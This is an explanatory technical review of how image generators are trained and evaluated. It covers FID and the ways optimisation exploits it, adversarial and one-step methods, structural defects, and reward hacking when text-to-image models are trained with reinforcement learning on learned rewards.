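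FD-loss was applied to generators that had already finished their normal training. It improved the FID of the largest pMF model from 2.29 to 0.72. It also converted JiT, a diffusion-type model that normally needs 200 passes to produce an image, into a one-step generator. With one pass, a medium-sized JiT's FID improved from 292 to 0.77.

These scores are far better than the 1.68 of real validation photographs, so FID can no longer measure how much room for improvement remains. They also do not show that FD-loss beats GAT, the transformer-based GAN that reached 2.18, because FD-loss trains the generator on the same metric used to score it.

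Yang and colleagues therefore also measured the distance with five other encoders. For each encoder, they divided the distance between the generated images and the training photographs by the distance between the validation photographs and the training photographs. Real photographs score 1 by definition, and a ratio of 2 means that the generated images are twice as far from the training photographs as the validation photographs are. The last column of the table averages the six ratios. "Three encoders" means training with Inception, SigLIP (trained on captioned pictures) and MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images).

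| Generator | Training | FID | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | Original | 2.29 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H | FD-loss, Inception only | 0.72 | 4.86 |
| pMF-H | FD-loss, three encoders | 0.77 | 1.89 |
| JiT-B | Original, 200 passes | 3.71 | 15.65 |
| JiT-B | FD-loss, Inception only | 0.76 | 22.48 |
| JiT-B | FD-loss, three encoders | 1.00 | 5.53 |

Training on Inception alone also improved pMF-H according to the wider set of encoders. It improved JiT-B's FID almost fivefold but made its average ratio worse. Cutting the number of passes from 200 to one could explain part of the worse ratio, but the version trained on three encoders also used one pass and did much better, so the choice of encoder mattered.

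### When the score improves and the images do not

In one test, Yang and colleagues deliberately over-optimised Inception-based scores by using a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The pMF-B generator reached an Inception Score of 660, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But its images had clear artifacts and unnatural colours, and its average ratio rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call this behaviour "Fréchet hacking" and demonstrate it with a single noise pattern. They froze the generator, pMF-B, and trained the pattern to lower FID when added to all the generator's images. It lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but added visible fine-grained artifacts. Measured with Inception's features, the pattern was therefore a false improvement, at least in the statistics of the whole collection.

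The problem also arose in an ordinary training run. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000 of training JiT-B on Inception features, the Inception-based distance fell by 29.4 per cent while the CLIP-based distance rose by 8.5 per cent. This resembles training BigGAN against a frozen discriminator, because Inception's weights were fixed, but the damage was much slower.

### An encoder that keeps learning

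AdvFD keeps the three fixed encoders of FD-loss and adds a fourth whose weights change during training. One round works as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of real photographs and generates a batch of images.
2. It computes the distance between the two collections with each of the fixed encoders and with the learning encoder.
3. It changes the generator's weights to lower the fixed encoders' distances plus 0.1 times the learning encoder's distance. All the encoders stay as they are.
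4. It freezes the generator and changes the learning encoder's weights to raise that encoder's distance, with a limit on the size of the step.

The fourth encoder acts as a discriminator, although it does not score individual images. It learns features that differ between the real and generated collections, and the generator then reduces those differences.

The learning encoder could exploit its own objective. Doubling all its outputs would multiply the distance by four without revealing any new difference between the images. Gao and colleagues prevent this with whitening, which rescales the features by the statistics of the real ones:

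ψ̄(x) = (ψ(x) − μ)(Σ + εI)^(−1/2)

ψ(x) is the encoder's output for image x, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of its outputs for real images, and εI is a small constant term that keeps the calculation stable. With one feature, this amounts to subtracting the real mean and dividing by the real standard deviation, so doubling every output changes nothing.

The evaluation of the method on JiT-B measured FID and the average ratio for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, three encoders not used in training.

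| Training of JiT-B | FID | Ratio for unused encoders |
|---|---|---|
| FD-loss with three encoders | 1.00 | 8.45 |
| The same, trained as long as AdvFD | 1.71 | 8.63 |
| With a fourth encoder, frozen | 1.62 | 8.71 |
| With a patch discriminator | 0.90 | 8.90 |
| AdvFD without whitening | 10.69 | 40.54 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 6.03 |

The most informative comparison is between freezing and training AdvFD's extra encoder, which starts as a copy of Inception, the network that the noise pattern exploited. Adding this copy as a frozen fourth encoder made both scores worse, while letting it learn improved both. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from keeping the encoder fixed, not from Inception's design. Extra training time doesn't explain the gain, since training longer with FD-loss alone made the results worse. That run even worsened FID, one of its own targets, so it may have suffered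 from instability as well as exploitation.

A conventional patch discriminator improved FID but not the ratio for unused encoders. Adding adversarial feedback is therefore not enough by itself, although this is a single comparison in a training scheme designed around AdvFD. AdvFD also helped some models more than others. It lowered the ratio from 5.46 to 3.20 on the medium-sized JiT, but only from 2.69 to 2.50 on the largest pMF. Even the best of these generators produced images two and a half times as far from the training photographs as real validation photographs are.

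### Choosing better encoders

Replacing Inception changes what a generator learns, but no encoder is sensitive to everything. Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on five encoders in turn, and each time the generator's ratio improved most for the encoder it trained on. Training on SigLIP alone worsened FID from 3.31 to 7.71, while training on Inception lowered it to 0.81. Yet the SigLIP-trained generator produced better-formed objects, so a developer choosing between the two by FID would have rejected the better images.

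Combining fixed encoders leaves fewer errors unpenalized. The CLIP-based ratio, which none of these runs trained on, fell from 23.30 to 21.07 with Inception alone, to 10.84 with SigLIP alone, and to 9.81 with Inception, SigLIP and MAE together. Yang and colleagues still believe that some flaws escape all six encoders they tested, and they warn that the average ratio could be exploited too.

### Kernel distances and statistical tests

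Another approach keeps the encoder but replaces the comparison of means and covariances with a kernel distance, which scores the similarity of every pair of images. The distance is the average similarity within the real set plus the average within the generated set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. Kernel Inception Distance (KID), the best-known version, measures similarity with a formula that depends on products of up to three features, so it can detect some differences that FID misses. It can't detect the difference between the two-point data and the bell curve in the table above, because the values, their squares and their cubes average 0, 1 and 0 in both. The averages first differ at the fourth power, where they are 1 for the points and 3 for the bell curve.

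KID also failed to distinguish Chen's noise images from the held-out photographs, giving both scores of practically zero. A Gaussian kernel can in principle respond to differences of every order, but it may need many samples to detect them.

Chen proposes a calibrated test, ZID, which combines six measurements of how similar images are within the real set and within the generated set. To check whether a score could be due to chance, the program mixes the two sets, relabels the images at random and recomputes the score, hundreds of times. The noise images scored 17.2, higher than all 499 random relabellings, while held-out photographs scored an unremarkable 0.86.

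Chen also altered the features of real images in eight controlled ways, such as reducing their variety, and compared ZID with 12 established measures on samples of 200. Every established measure, including FID and KID, detected at least one type of alteration no more than 8 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 5 per cent. ZID detected every type at least 70 per cent of the time. FID did especially badly on loss of variety. When one set had lost a little variety and another much more, FID gave the more collapsed set the worse score in only 27 of 100 comparisons. The sample was very small for FID, and Chen chose the alterations, but the result is a reason not to rely on FID alone to detect mode collapse.

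This kind of test detects whether two collections of images differ, but it doesn't measure how good the images are. The noise experiment also doesn't show that ZID would be safe to train on, because Chen optimised the noise against FID's statistics, and nobody has reported what happens when a generator is trained to lower ZID.

### Evaluation and training are different uses

Much of the original evidence for FID comes from images that were not optimized to lower it. Heusel and colleagues added noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to images and found that FID rose steadily with the amount of damage. This supports using FID to compare generators with ordinary faults. A generator trained on FID is a harder case, because it keeps faults that FID does not penalize and may add others that lower the score.

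The two uses overlap because, as Barratt and Sharma point out, developers also optimise a metric when they use it to decide when to stop training, which settings to keep or which architecture to publish. This optimisation is much weaker than following a gradient, since developers can only select among the generators they happen to train. The class-matching experiment shows that selection alone can still lower FID by about a tenth without improving the images.

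A metric that played no part in training is therefore better evidence than the one the generator trained on. This is why the CLIP-based distance revealed the problem in Gao and colleagues' run. It would become a less useful check if developers began using it to choose their models.

### Better single images can raise the distance

Even when a generator has not exploited FID, the metric does not measure the quality of individual images. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model, using captions and photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. Increasing the denoising steps from 15 to 50 reduced numerical errors in each image and raised the score from ImageReward, a network that predicts which pictures people prefer. But FID also rose, which normally indicates worse quality.

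To find out why, they split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space:

FD(w) = E[(w · (x − T(x)))²]

Here x is a point from the bell curve fitted to the real features, T(x) is where the optimal transport map to the generated bell curve sends x, and w is a direction vector of length 1. The contributions from a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance.

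One of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24 per cent of the FID at 50 steps and for two thirds of the increase. Lee and Kim compared it with concepts described in words and found that it mostly reflected how simple the composition was. The model's pictures tended to show a single clear subject, whereas COCO photographs are often cluttered. Extra steps made the model's pictures even simpler.

FID was therefore measuring a real difference from the reference photographs. A generator trained to lower it would be rewarded for making its scenes more cluttered, whether or not the objects in them looked better. ImageReward is also a learned score with its own errors, so the experiment does not prove that people would prefer every image made with more steps. But it shows why similarity to the reference photographs and image quality need to be measured separately.

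### Human judgement

People can judge realism without an encoder. HYPE, a protocol from 2019, measures how often people mistake generated images for real ones, or how long they need to see an image to tell the difference. Such a measure is of little use once people can only guess, as happened with the synthetic faces in the Content Authenticity Initiative's experiment.

Yang and colleagues showed 17 people pairs of unlabelled grids, each containing nine images of the same ImageNet class, and asked which grid looked more realistic. Over 2,929 votes, people preferred the generators trained with FD-loss on three encoders to the original versions in all three model families. FD-loss therefore improved how the images looked to people as well as the encoders' scores. People still preferred real photographs to images from the best generator, even though its FID was less than half that of real photographs.

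People also miss some flaws when they vote on image quality. Someone looking at nine pictures of a church cannot tell that the generator never draws people in front of one, or that it has copied a training photograph. Voting is also too slow for training, where one step of FD-loss scores 1,024 images, and it provides no gradient to show how a pixel should change. Developers who want to train on human judgement therefore fit a network to people's choices and train the generator on its scores. The generator can then exploit that network's errors, as it can a discriminator's.

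## Do generators trained without a discriminator avoid these mistakes?

Diffusion models learn without a discriminator, so their errors help test whether indirect feedback causes unrealistic images. They leave out fewer kinds of image than GANs, but they still produce extra fingers, impossible joints and reflections that don't match the scene.

### Predicting noise that the program added

In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) trained a network to estimate the noise added to a photograph.

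1. The program draws a real image, x₀, from the collection.
2. It picks a noise level t at random from 1 to 1,000 and draws a random number from a bell curve for every brightness value. Together these numbers form the noise, ε.
3. It mixes the image and the noise: x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.
4. The network receives x_t and t and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t).
5. The program computes the loss, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², and moves the network's weights one step in the direction that lowers it.

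The number ᾱ_t follows a fixed schedule. It is almost 1 at the lowest noise level and about 0.00004 at the highest, where practically nothing of the image remains.

Suppose one brightness value is 0.8, its noise is −0.5 and ᾱ_t is 0.64. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5), or 0.34. If the network estimates the noise as −0.3, the squared error is 0.04, and its slope is positive, so the estimate should be lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the correct answer is known because the program added the noise.

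No second network scores the denoiser's estimate, so the denoiser has no discriminator to exploit. It can lower its average loss only by predicting the noise more accurately.

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the best estimate is an average over them. Suppose the real data are the numbers −1 and +1, equally common, and the noisy value is 0.5. The best estimate of the clean value is above 0.999 when ᾱ_t is 0.9, 0.61 when ᾱ_t is 0.5, and 0.05 when ᾱ_t is 0.01. The last estimate is far from both real values, so removing all the noise in one pass would produce the same blur as a pixel loss.

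Diffusion models avoid the blur by removing the noise gradually:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − (1 − α_t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t + σ_t z

Here α_t is the ratio of ᾱ_t to ᾱ_{t−1}, z is fresh noise and σ_t sets its strength. Each pass subtracts a little of the estimated noise, so the next estimate starts from a slightly cleaner image that fewer originals could have produced. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 passes. Their model's FID on CIFAR-10 was 3.17, compared with 3.26 for a StyleGAN2 with augmentation. Both models were trained without class labels.

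Later methods need fewer passes, but a model trained to use many produces much worse images when limited to one. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) measured this on ImageNet. Cutting the number of steps from 25 to one raised the FID of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 20 to 186, and that of RAE, a diffusion-type model trained on ImageNet, from 2.6 to 303.

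### What the diffusion loss leaves unscored

The diffusion loss discourages omissions more directly than a discriminator does. A discriminator does little to penalize a generator that produces only empty churches, because each image looks plausible. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from every training photograph, including those with people in front of the church, and its loss rises when it does this badly.

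The loss gives direct feedback on the noise estimate, but it never evaluates a finished generated image, as a GAN's discriminator does. During training, every noisy input comes from a real photograph. During generation, the network works on its own earlier output, so an error in one pass can affect all the later ones.

The squared error also adds up over pixels, so a mistake that covers few pixels adds little to the total, however obvious it is to a person. Developers can change how much each noise level counts, which affects picture quality. The loss that Ho and colleagues derived from probability theory gave an FID of 13.51. Dropping its weights, which reduced the emphasis on nearly clean images, improved the FID to 3.17. The model trained with this simpler loss described the data less accurately by the theory's own measure but produced better pictures.

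### Extra fingers and impossible joints

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SALART-VQA*, collected conspicuous defects from current image generators. They generated about 13,000 images, mainly with Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 [klein], using prompts that described realistic scenes and never asked for errors. From these and a small existing collection, they kept 356 images, each with a defect that a person could locate and describe unambiguously, and sorted the defects into five types.

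| Type | What is wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Count | The number of small repeated parts | Extra fingers, missing teeth or wheels |
| Topology | How parts connect or overlap | Merged, detached or intersecting parts |
| Local structure | The shape of a single part | A hand reduced to a lump, smeared detail |
| Anatomy | The large-scale plan of a body | An extra leg, an impossible arrangement of limbs |
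| Plausibility | Physics, identity or text | Impossible reflections, unreadable writing |

GANs make most of these types of errors too. Goodfellow's animals with the wrong number of body parts had faulty anatomy, the images with four squares instead of three had the wrong count, and StyleGAN2's ragged pupils were faults in local structure. StyleGAN2's mismatched corneal reflections were implausible in the same way as an impossible mirror reflection.

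The 356 images are less than 3 per cent of the 13,000, but that share doesn't show how often the generators make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many difficult scenes, such as people partly hidden by barriers or leaning on surfaces, which would raise the share, and discarded defective images that were too complicated for their questions, which would lower it. They report that Imagen 4 produced the fewest conspicuous structural defects and that most of the defects in the Midjourney images they kept were in hands and limbs.

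The collection shows that these errors remain common enough to collect in 2026, but it also doesn't show that a diffusion loss alone produced each one. The study does not describe how the generators were trained, and commercial developers may add adversarial or reward-based training.

Still, these errors resemble those of GANs, which suggests that the two methods share some causes. A hand has many joints and takes up few pixels. Some of its fingers are often hidden, so an accurate photograph may show only four. Under either method, a network can learn what fingers look like without learning how many belong on a hand.

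Automatic inspection cannot yet detect these defects reliably. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to find them. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 99.4 per cent of the defective images but also about half of the comparable real photographs. It correctly identified the presence, location and nature of the defect in only 53.3 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged none of the real photographs but missed more than half of the defects, whereas human raters made almost no mistakes.

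### Why discriminators came back

Running a large network dozens of times is slow, especially for video. Mao and colleagues report that large video diffusion models can take minutes per clip on data-centre hardware. Developers therefore use distillation, which trains a fast student model to do in one or a few passes what a slower teacher model does in many.

The simplest approach trains the student to reproduce the teacher's finished image. But a student with fewer passes has less capacity to do this exactly, and Lin and colleagues note that losses based on matching individual points then lead to some blur. When the student cannot predict which of several sharp images the teacher would produce, the squared error again favours their average.

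A discriminator can reject that average, because neither real photographs nor the teacher's images are blurred. It only requires the student to produce something that belongs among the examples, not to reproduce one particular answer. Mao and colleagues describe several ways that adversarial distillation adds this feedback.

- ADD combines a discriminator that examines pixels with a loss based on the teacher's noise estimates.
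- LADD gives its discriminator the features of a pretrained diffusion model.
- SDXL-Lightning adds noise to both the teacher's and the student's images before the discriminator compares them in one-step training. This helps keep the gradient from vanishing.
- OSV, a video model, first uses real videos as the discriminator's examples and later uses videos from the teacher.

Adversarial post-training continues training a finished diffusion model against a discriminator. A method called APT used it to produce a one-step video generator.

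Adding a discriminator back also brings back its blind spots, as happened in ROAD. But Lin and colleagues cite evidence that a main cause of artifacts in one-step models is that the generator has too few layers. It has to turn noise into a finished image in one pass through those layers, while a multistep model goes through all its layers again at each step.

### A fixed mapping from noise to images

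Adversarial flow models, which Lin and colleagues introduced in November 2025, keep the generator from drifting between equally valid mappings by adding a term that favours one of them:

L_G = L_adv + λ (1/n) E[‖G(z) − z‖²]

L_adv is the adversarial loss, here R3GAN's relativistic loss. The random input z must contain the same number of values, n, as the image so that the program can subtract one from the other. The extra term is the average squared distance between an input and its output, and λ sets its weight.

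Suppose z is a single number drawn from a standard bell curve and the real data are −2 and +2, equally common. A generator that sends negative inputs to −2 and positive ones to +2 matches the data perfectly, but so does one that does the reverse. A discriminator cannot distinguish them because it receives only the outputs. The extra term separates them because the average squared distance between input and output is 1.8 for the first generator and 8.2 for the second. For inputs drawn from a bell curve, Brenier's theorem guarantees that exactly one mapping matches the data with the smallest average squared distance.

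In a similar one-dimensional experiment, adversarial flow models learned the same mapping from different starting weights, while standard GANs learned different ones. On ImageNet, Lin and colleagues trained a small model with standard transformer networks for 20 passes through the data. Without the extra term, training diverged at every gradient penalty strength they tried, and the FID was above 170. With the term and the best settings, the FID was about 54.

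The term has a drawback, because it is minimized on its own when G(z) = z, which returns the noise unchanged. With λ held at 0.2, the FID after 100 passes was 29.4. Gradually lowering λ to 0.01 improved it to 8.51. The discriminator's gradient also varied in size between models, so Lin and colleagues rescaled it to keep the balance between the two terms stable.

Their largest standard model, with 28 layers, reached an FID of 2.38 in one pass. To test whether depth limits one-step generators, they ran the image through the same layers two or four times within a single pass, without producing an intermediate image. They left the discriminator's depth unchanged.

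| Generator | FID |
|---|---|
| 28 layers, one pass | 2.38 |
| 28 layers, two passes | 2.11 |
| 56 layers, one pass | 2.08 |
| 28 layers, four passes | 2.02 |
| 112 layers, one pass | 1.94 |

The deeper generators did slightly better than multistep models with the same number of weights and about the same computation. This supports the claim that a lack of depth had limited one-step generation, although Lin and colleagues measured FID and did not count artifacts.

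Lin and colleagues reached the FID of 2.38 partly by also training the generator to raise the score of a fixed ImageNet classifier, which lowered FID from 3.98 to 2.54. Augmenting the discriminator's images then lowered it to 2.38. FID also uses features from an ImageNet classifier, so the gain from the classifier may overstate how much the pictures improved.

The result without the classifier is a better test of what a discriminator adds. Working in the same compressed image space, two diffusion-type models, DiT and SiT, scored 9.62 and 8.30 with 250 steps, while the adversarial model scored 3.98 with one step. Diffusion models normally close this gap with guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the network's estimates with and without the class label. Lin and colleagues suggest that squared error penalizes all differences of the same size equally, while a discriminator learns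 which ones matter for the structure of an image. Diffusion-type models that work in the feature space of a pretrained encoder have since scored below 2 without guidance, so this benefit does not require a discriminator.

The fixed mapping makes training more stable but does not correct the discriminator's scores. The method still needs measures against vanishing gradients, and updating the largest model takes 1.88 times as much computation as an update in a comparable method without a discriminator.

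### One step without a discriminator

*Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) introduced MeanFlow, the closest one-step relative of the diffusion loss. Flow models mix an image x with noise e as (1 − t)x + te and learn the velocity e − x, the direction from the image to the noise. The best estimate of this velocity changes between the noise and the image, so a single long step in the initial direction ends in the wrong place. MeanFlow instead learns the average velocity u over an interval of time. Subtracting the average for the full interval (t = 0 to t = 1) from pure noise gives the image in one step.

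Nobody can tell the network the correct average, but it has a known relation to the velocity v at time t:

v = u + (t − r) du/dt

Here r is the start of the stretch. Computing du/dt requires v, but the original method used e − x instead. That quantity differs for every pairing of image and noise, and the calculation magnified this variation, so the loss was noisy and did not fall steadily. *Improved Mean Flows* (Geng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's own estimate of v in the calculation and compares the resulting prediction with the known quantity e − x. With other improvements, this lowered the FID on ImageNet from 3.43 to 1.72, without a teacher or a pretrained feature encoder.

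Drifting Models compare whole batches of images instead. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) moves each generated image towards similar real images and away from similar generated ones, then trains the generator to produce the moved version. If an image's real neighbours average 1 on some feature and its generated neighbours average 0.3, the feature should rise by 0.7. Moving images away from other generated ones makes the generator less likely to produce the same image repeatedly. When the generated and real collections match, the averages agree and the movement stops, but Deng and colleagues acknowledge that in general the movement could also stop before the collections match.

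The method needs a measure of how similar images are, and pixel distance is a poor one. Deng and colleagues use a frozen encoder trained on unlabeled images, and they could not get the method to work on ImageNet without an encoder.

Two later methods keep the encoder and change the movements. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents W-Flow, which matches the generated batch to the real one as a whole, so that each real image gets its share of the generated images. In theory, the movements stop only when the generated and real distributions are identical. In a comparison of small models, W-Flow reached an FID of 7.08, against 8.46 for Drifting. The largest W-Flow model generates images about 100 times faster than multistep models with similar FIDs.

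The other method, TDAC, takes into account that all the images depend on the same weights, so moving one image may disturb others. In *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action*, Liang, Huang and Ling (2026) choose movements that the generator can learn jointly through small changes to its weights, provided the movements still bring the two distributions closer. The table gives each method's best one-pass FID on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

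| Method | Discriminator | Pretrained feature encoder | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow | No | No | 3.43 |
| Adversarial flow model, 112 layers | Yes | No | 1.94 |
| Improved MeanFlow | No | No | 1.72 |
| Drifting | No | Yes | 1.54 |
| W-Flow | No | Yes | 1.29 |
| TDAC | No | Yes | 1.05 |

The three methods with the lowest FIDs all rely on a frozen encoder, so their training still depends on learned features even without a discriminator. As with FD-loss, the generator gets no correction for differences that the encoder's features don't capture, so even W-Flow's guarantee applies only to those features. Liang and colleagues leave tests of other encoders to future work. Real validation photographs score 1.68, so differences among the lowest FIDs are weak evidence about realism.

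### One step compared with many

*Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models*, published in March 2026, compared one-step and multistep models on the same ImageNet classes. It also used PickScore, a network that predicts which images people prefer. The table shows results with each model's recommended guidance.

| Model | Training data | Steps | FID | PickScore |
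|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved MeanFlow | ImageNet | 1 | 3.85 | 20.13 |
| Improved MeanFlow | ImageNet | 25 | 5.62 | 20.41 |
| SoFlow | ImageNet | 1 | 3.97 | 19.95 |
| SiT | ImageNet | about 32 | 3.83 | 20.17 |
| RAE | ImageNet | 25 | 2.61 | 20.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Captioned images | 25 | 20.14 | 22.04 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Captioned images | 25 | 25.67 | 22.13 |

The FIDs differ from those in the original papers, partly because the benchmark compared the images with validation photographs. MeanFlow and Improved MeanFlow had low FIDs but produced visibly distorted faces, scuba divers and fine details, while Stable Diffusion and FLUX produced more coherent pictures. Giving Improved MeanFlow 25 steps raised its PickScore but worsened its FID.

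The benchmark attributes the distortions to one-step generation, but its figures suggest that training data matters too. SiT used about 32 steps and had almost the same PickScore as Improved MeanFlow, which used one. The benchmark also ranks RAE's images below those of the models trained on captioned pictures, although RAE also took 25 steps. Stable Diffusion and FLUX learned from far more varied images, and their FIDs are worse because their pictures resemble ImageNet less.

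The distorted faces are stronger evidence about indirect feedback than the defects from commercial generators, because the training of MeanFlow and Improved MeanFlow is public. Both learned by regression on real images mixed with known noise, without a discriminator or feature encoder to exploit. A pretrained autoencoder turns their compressed output into pixels. It could blur an eyelash or a strand of hair, but is unlikely to cause a misshapen diver.

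## Do systems trained on a learned reward exploit it in the same way?

A reward model is a network fitted to people's choices. Training a generator to raise its score is a form of reinforcement learning, where the generator is called the policy because it chooses the actions. Like discriminators, reward models miss some flaws and favor some features they shouldn't. But a GAN's discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest images, whereas a reward model usually stays fixed, so its errors remain after the generator begins to exploit them.

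### A GAN as reinforcement learning

Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, compare GANs with a family of reinforcement learning methods that also use two networks. The actor chooses actions, the critic predicts how much reward they will bring, and the actor learns from the critic's predictions. Only the critic has direct access to the reward, just as only a GAN's discriminator has direct access to the real images.

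They make the comparison exact by describing a game.

1. The actor sets every pixel of an image.
2. The environment picks at random whether to show that image or a real one.
3. The reward is 1 if the image shown is real and 0 if it is the actor's.
4. The critic receives the image and predicts the reward.

A critic that predicts this reward is a discriminator. To match a GAN fully, the actor must have no access to the real image, because it could otherwise copy it. The critic must also use the 2014 logarithmic loss, and the actor must skip its update whenever the environment shows a real image.

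The actor in this game cannot affect the reward. If the environment shows real images half the time, the average reward is 0.5 whatever the actor draws. The critic learns which features accompany a reward, but it cannot learn from examples alone that drawing those features does not cause one. When the actor adds the features, the reward stays the same, so the critic soon lowers its score for them. Pfau and Vinyals trace the adversarial behaviour of GANs to this cycle.

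Unlike a GAN's discriminator, a fixed reward model is not updated as the policy learns. If it gives high scores to bright colours, a policy that adds them will keep earning more reward.

A fixed reward also doesn't encourage the policy to vary its output. Pfau and Vinyals note that when the actor can observe everything relevant, the optimal policy always takes the same action in the same situation. In a GAN, by contrast, the game has an equilibrium in which the generator reproduces the whole data distribution.

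Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the connection in the other direction, to train a policy from recordings of an expert when no reward is available. The earlier approach first inferred what the expert was trying to achieve and then ran reinforcement learning on the inferred goal, which could be slow. Their method trains a discriminator to tell the policy's actions from the expert's. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, gives the objective as

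min_π max_D E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))]

Here π is the policy, s is a situation and a is the action taken. D estimates the probability that the action came from the policy, so its labels are the reverse of those in the 2014 GAN. In each round, the policy acts, the discriminator trains on the new actions and the expert's, and a reinforcement learning step changes the policy to lower log D. The reward comes from D, so it keeps changing during training, as a GAN's discriminator does.

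### Learning from scores without slopes

Reinforcement learning can use the value of a score without its slope. A common method for image generators, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes several images from one prompt and compares their rewards:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

R_i is the reward of image i, and A_i is its advantage. If four images score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The program then raises the probability of the choices that led to the last image and lowers the probability of those that led to the first.

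A blind spot in the learned reward has much the same effect as one in a GAN's discriminator. If one of the two middle images shows a six-fingered hand and the other a normal one, both have an advantage of zero, so the update does not favour the normal hand.

### Text-to-image models trained on rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards.

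- HPS is a network fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures.
- Grounding DINO is an object detector, used to check whether the picture contains what the prompt asks for.
- ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
- The fourth reward combined HPS and Grounding DINO.

They tracked eight automatic scores during each run. Training mostly improved the scores related to the reward and often worsened the others. With HPS as the reward, the colours became vivid and then unnaturally saturated, and the pictures matched their prompts less well. The scores in this run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes centred on one object, with lower scores for aesthetics and human preference. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier progress, but the colours remained too strong.

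The same structural artifacts appeared with all four rewards. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, limbs appeared twice, and one picture merged a human body with a bear's head.

To test whether reward models penalize such artifacts, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had judged that only one contained artifacts. The table shows how often each reward model scored the artifact-free image higher.

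| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |

Four of the reward models had blind spots. HPS and DeQA did little better than chance, while Grounding DINO and ORM gave most pairs equal scores, and a tie gives the policy no reason to avoid the artifact. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA scored the flawed image higher more often than chance would readily explain, which suggests a false preference. But the images in each pair are different pictures, so something other than the artifact may have affected the scores.

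Reward training did not always make the pictures less realistic. Hong and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate the realism of pictures from a smaller and a larger version of Janus-Pro on the WISE benchmark. The table also includes ArtifactReward, an extra reward they designed to penalize artifacts.

| Reward used in training | Smaller model | With ArtifactReward | Larger model | With ArtifactReward |
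|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Every reward improved the smaller model's realism. The larger model trained on HPS is a clearer case of reward hacking, because its aesthetics rating rose from 0.55 to 0.65 while its realism fell. The original rewards did little to reduce the artifacts in any of the runs. This is more consistent with rewards that fail to detect malformed limbs than with rewards that favour them.

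ArtifactReward scores a picture by using a vision-language model to answer whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Hong and colleagues started with a short question and about 200 labelled images. A program repeatedly rewrote the question using the images the model got wrong, and kept the versions that best separated clean images from flawed ones. The final version scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images.

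The added reward raised realism in every configuration and usually improved the match to the prompt. It lowered the aesthetic rating in the runs that used HPS, partly because the colours became less exaggerated. But ArtifactReward also made mistakes, scoring the flawed image higher in 39 pairs, and longer training might exploit those errors.

### Staying close to the original model

A common precaution is to penalize the policy for moving away from the model it started as:

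maximize E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x) is the reward for output x, π_ref is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this expression produces each output with a probability proportional to π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β). It therefore still favours high-scoring outputs, but the penalty limits how strongly.

Suppose 99 per cent of the original model's pictures are ordinary and receive a reward of 1, while the other 1 per cent are defective and mistakenly receive a reward of 3.

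| β | Share of defective pictures at the optimum | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 2.99 |

A strong penalty keeps most pictures ordinary, but only by keeping the reward low. If a policy trained without a penalty stopped at an average reward of 1.71, about 36 per cent of its pictures would also be defective, because defective pictures are the only source of extra reward in this example.

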